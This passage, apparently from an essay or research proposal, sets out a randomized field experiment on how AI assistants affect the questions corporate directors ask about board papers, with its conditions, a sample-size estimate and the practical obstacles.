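A field experiment could test both claims. Companies would let researchers randomly assign each decision paper to one of four conditions: directors have no AI, all use the same assistant with only the board pack, all use the same assistant with the board pack and outside sources, or each uses a different assistant with outside sources. Before the meeting, independent reviewers with access to the company's records would list any important qualifications buried in each paper and facts missing from it. Directors would submit their questions in writing before hearing anyone else's.

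If AI frees directors from relying on management's account, those with outside sources should ask about more of the facts missing from that account. If it adds a common source of error, directors who share an assistant should tend to miss the same facts, and boards that use several assistants should miss fewer overall. The software that directors use to read their papers could also record whether they opened the original pages, which would directly measure whether they check what AI tells them.

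The researchers would need about 390 listed items for each of the four arrangements to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that somebody raises. If every paper had one such item and each board considered 40 papers a year, the study would need about 40 boards for a year.

Most directors already use a chatbot, so it would be difficult to keep them from using their own. Companies might also object to the records, because a log showing that a director hadn't opened a particular page would help a shareholder who sued. The researchers could avoid that objection by giving real directors old board papers from other companies, with known outcomes. Directors with nothing at stake might check less carefully than they would before a real vote, but comparing the four arrangements would still be informative.
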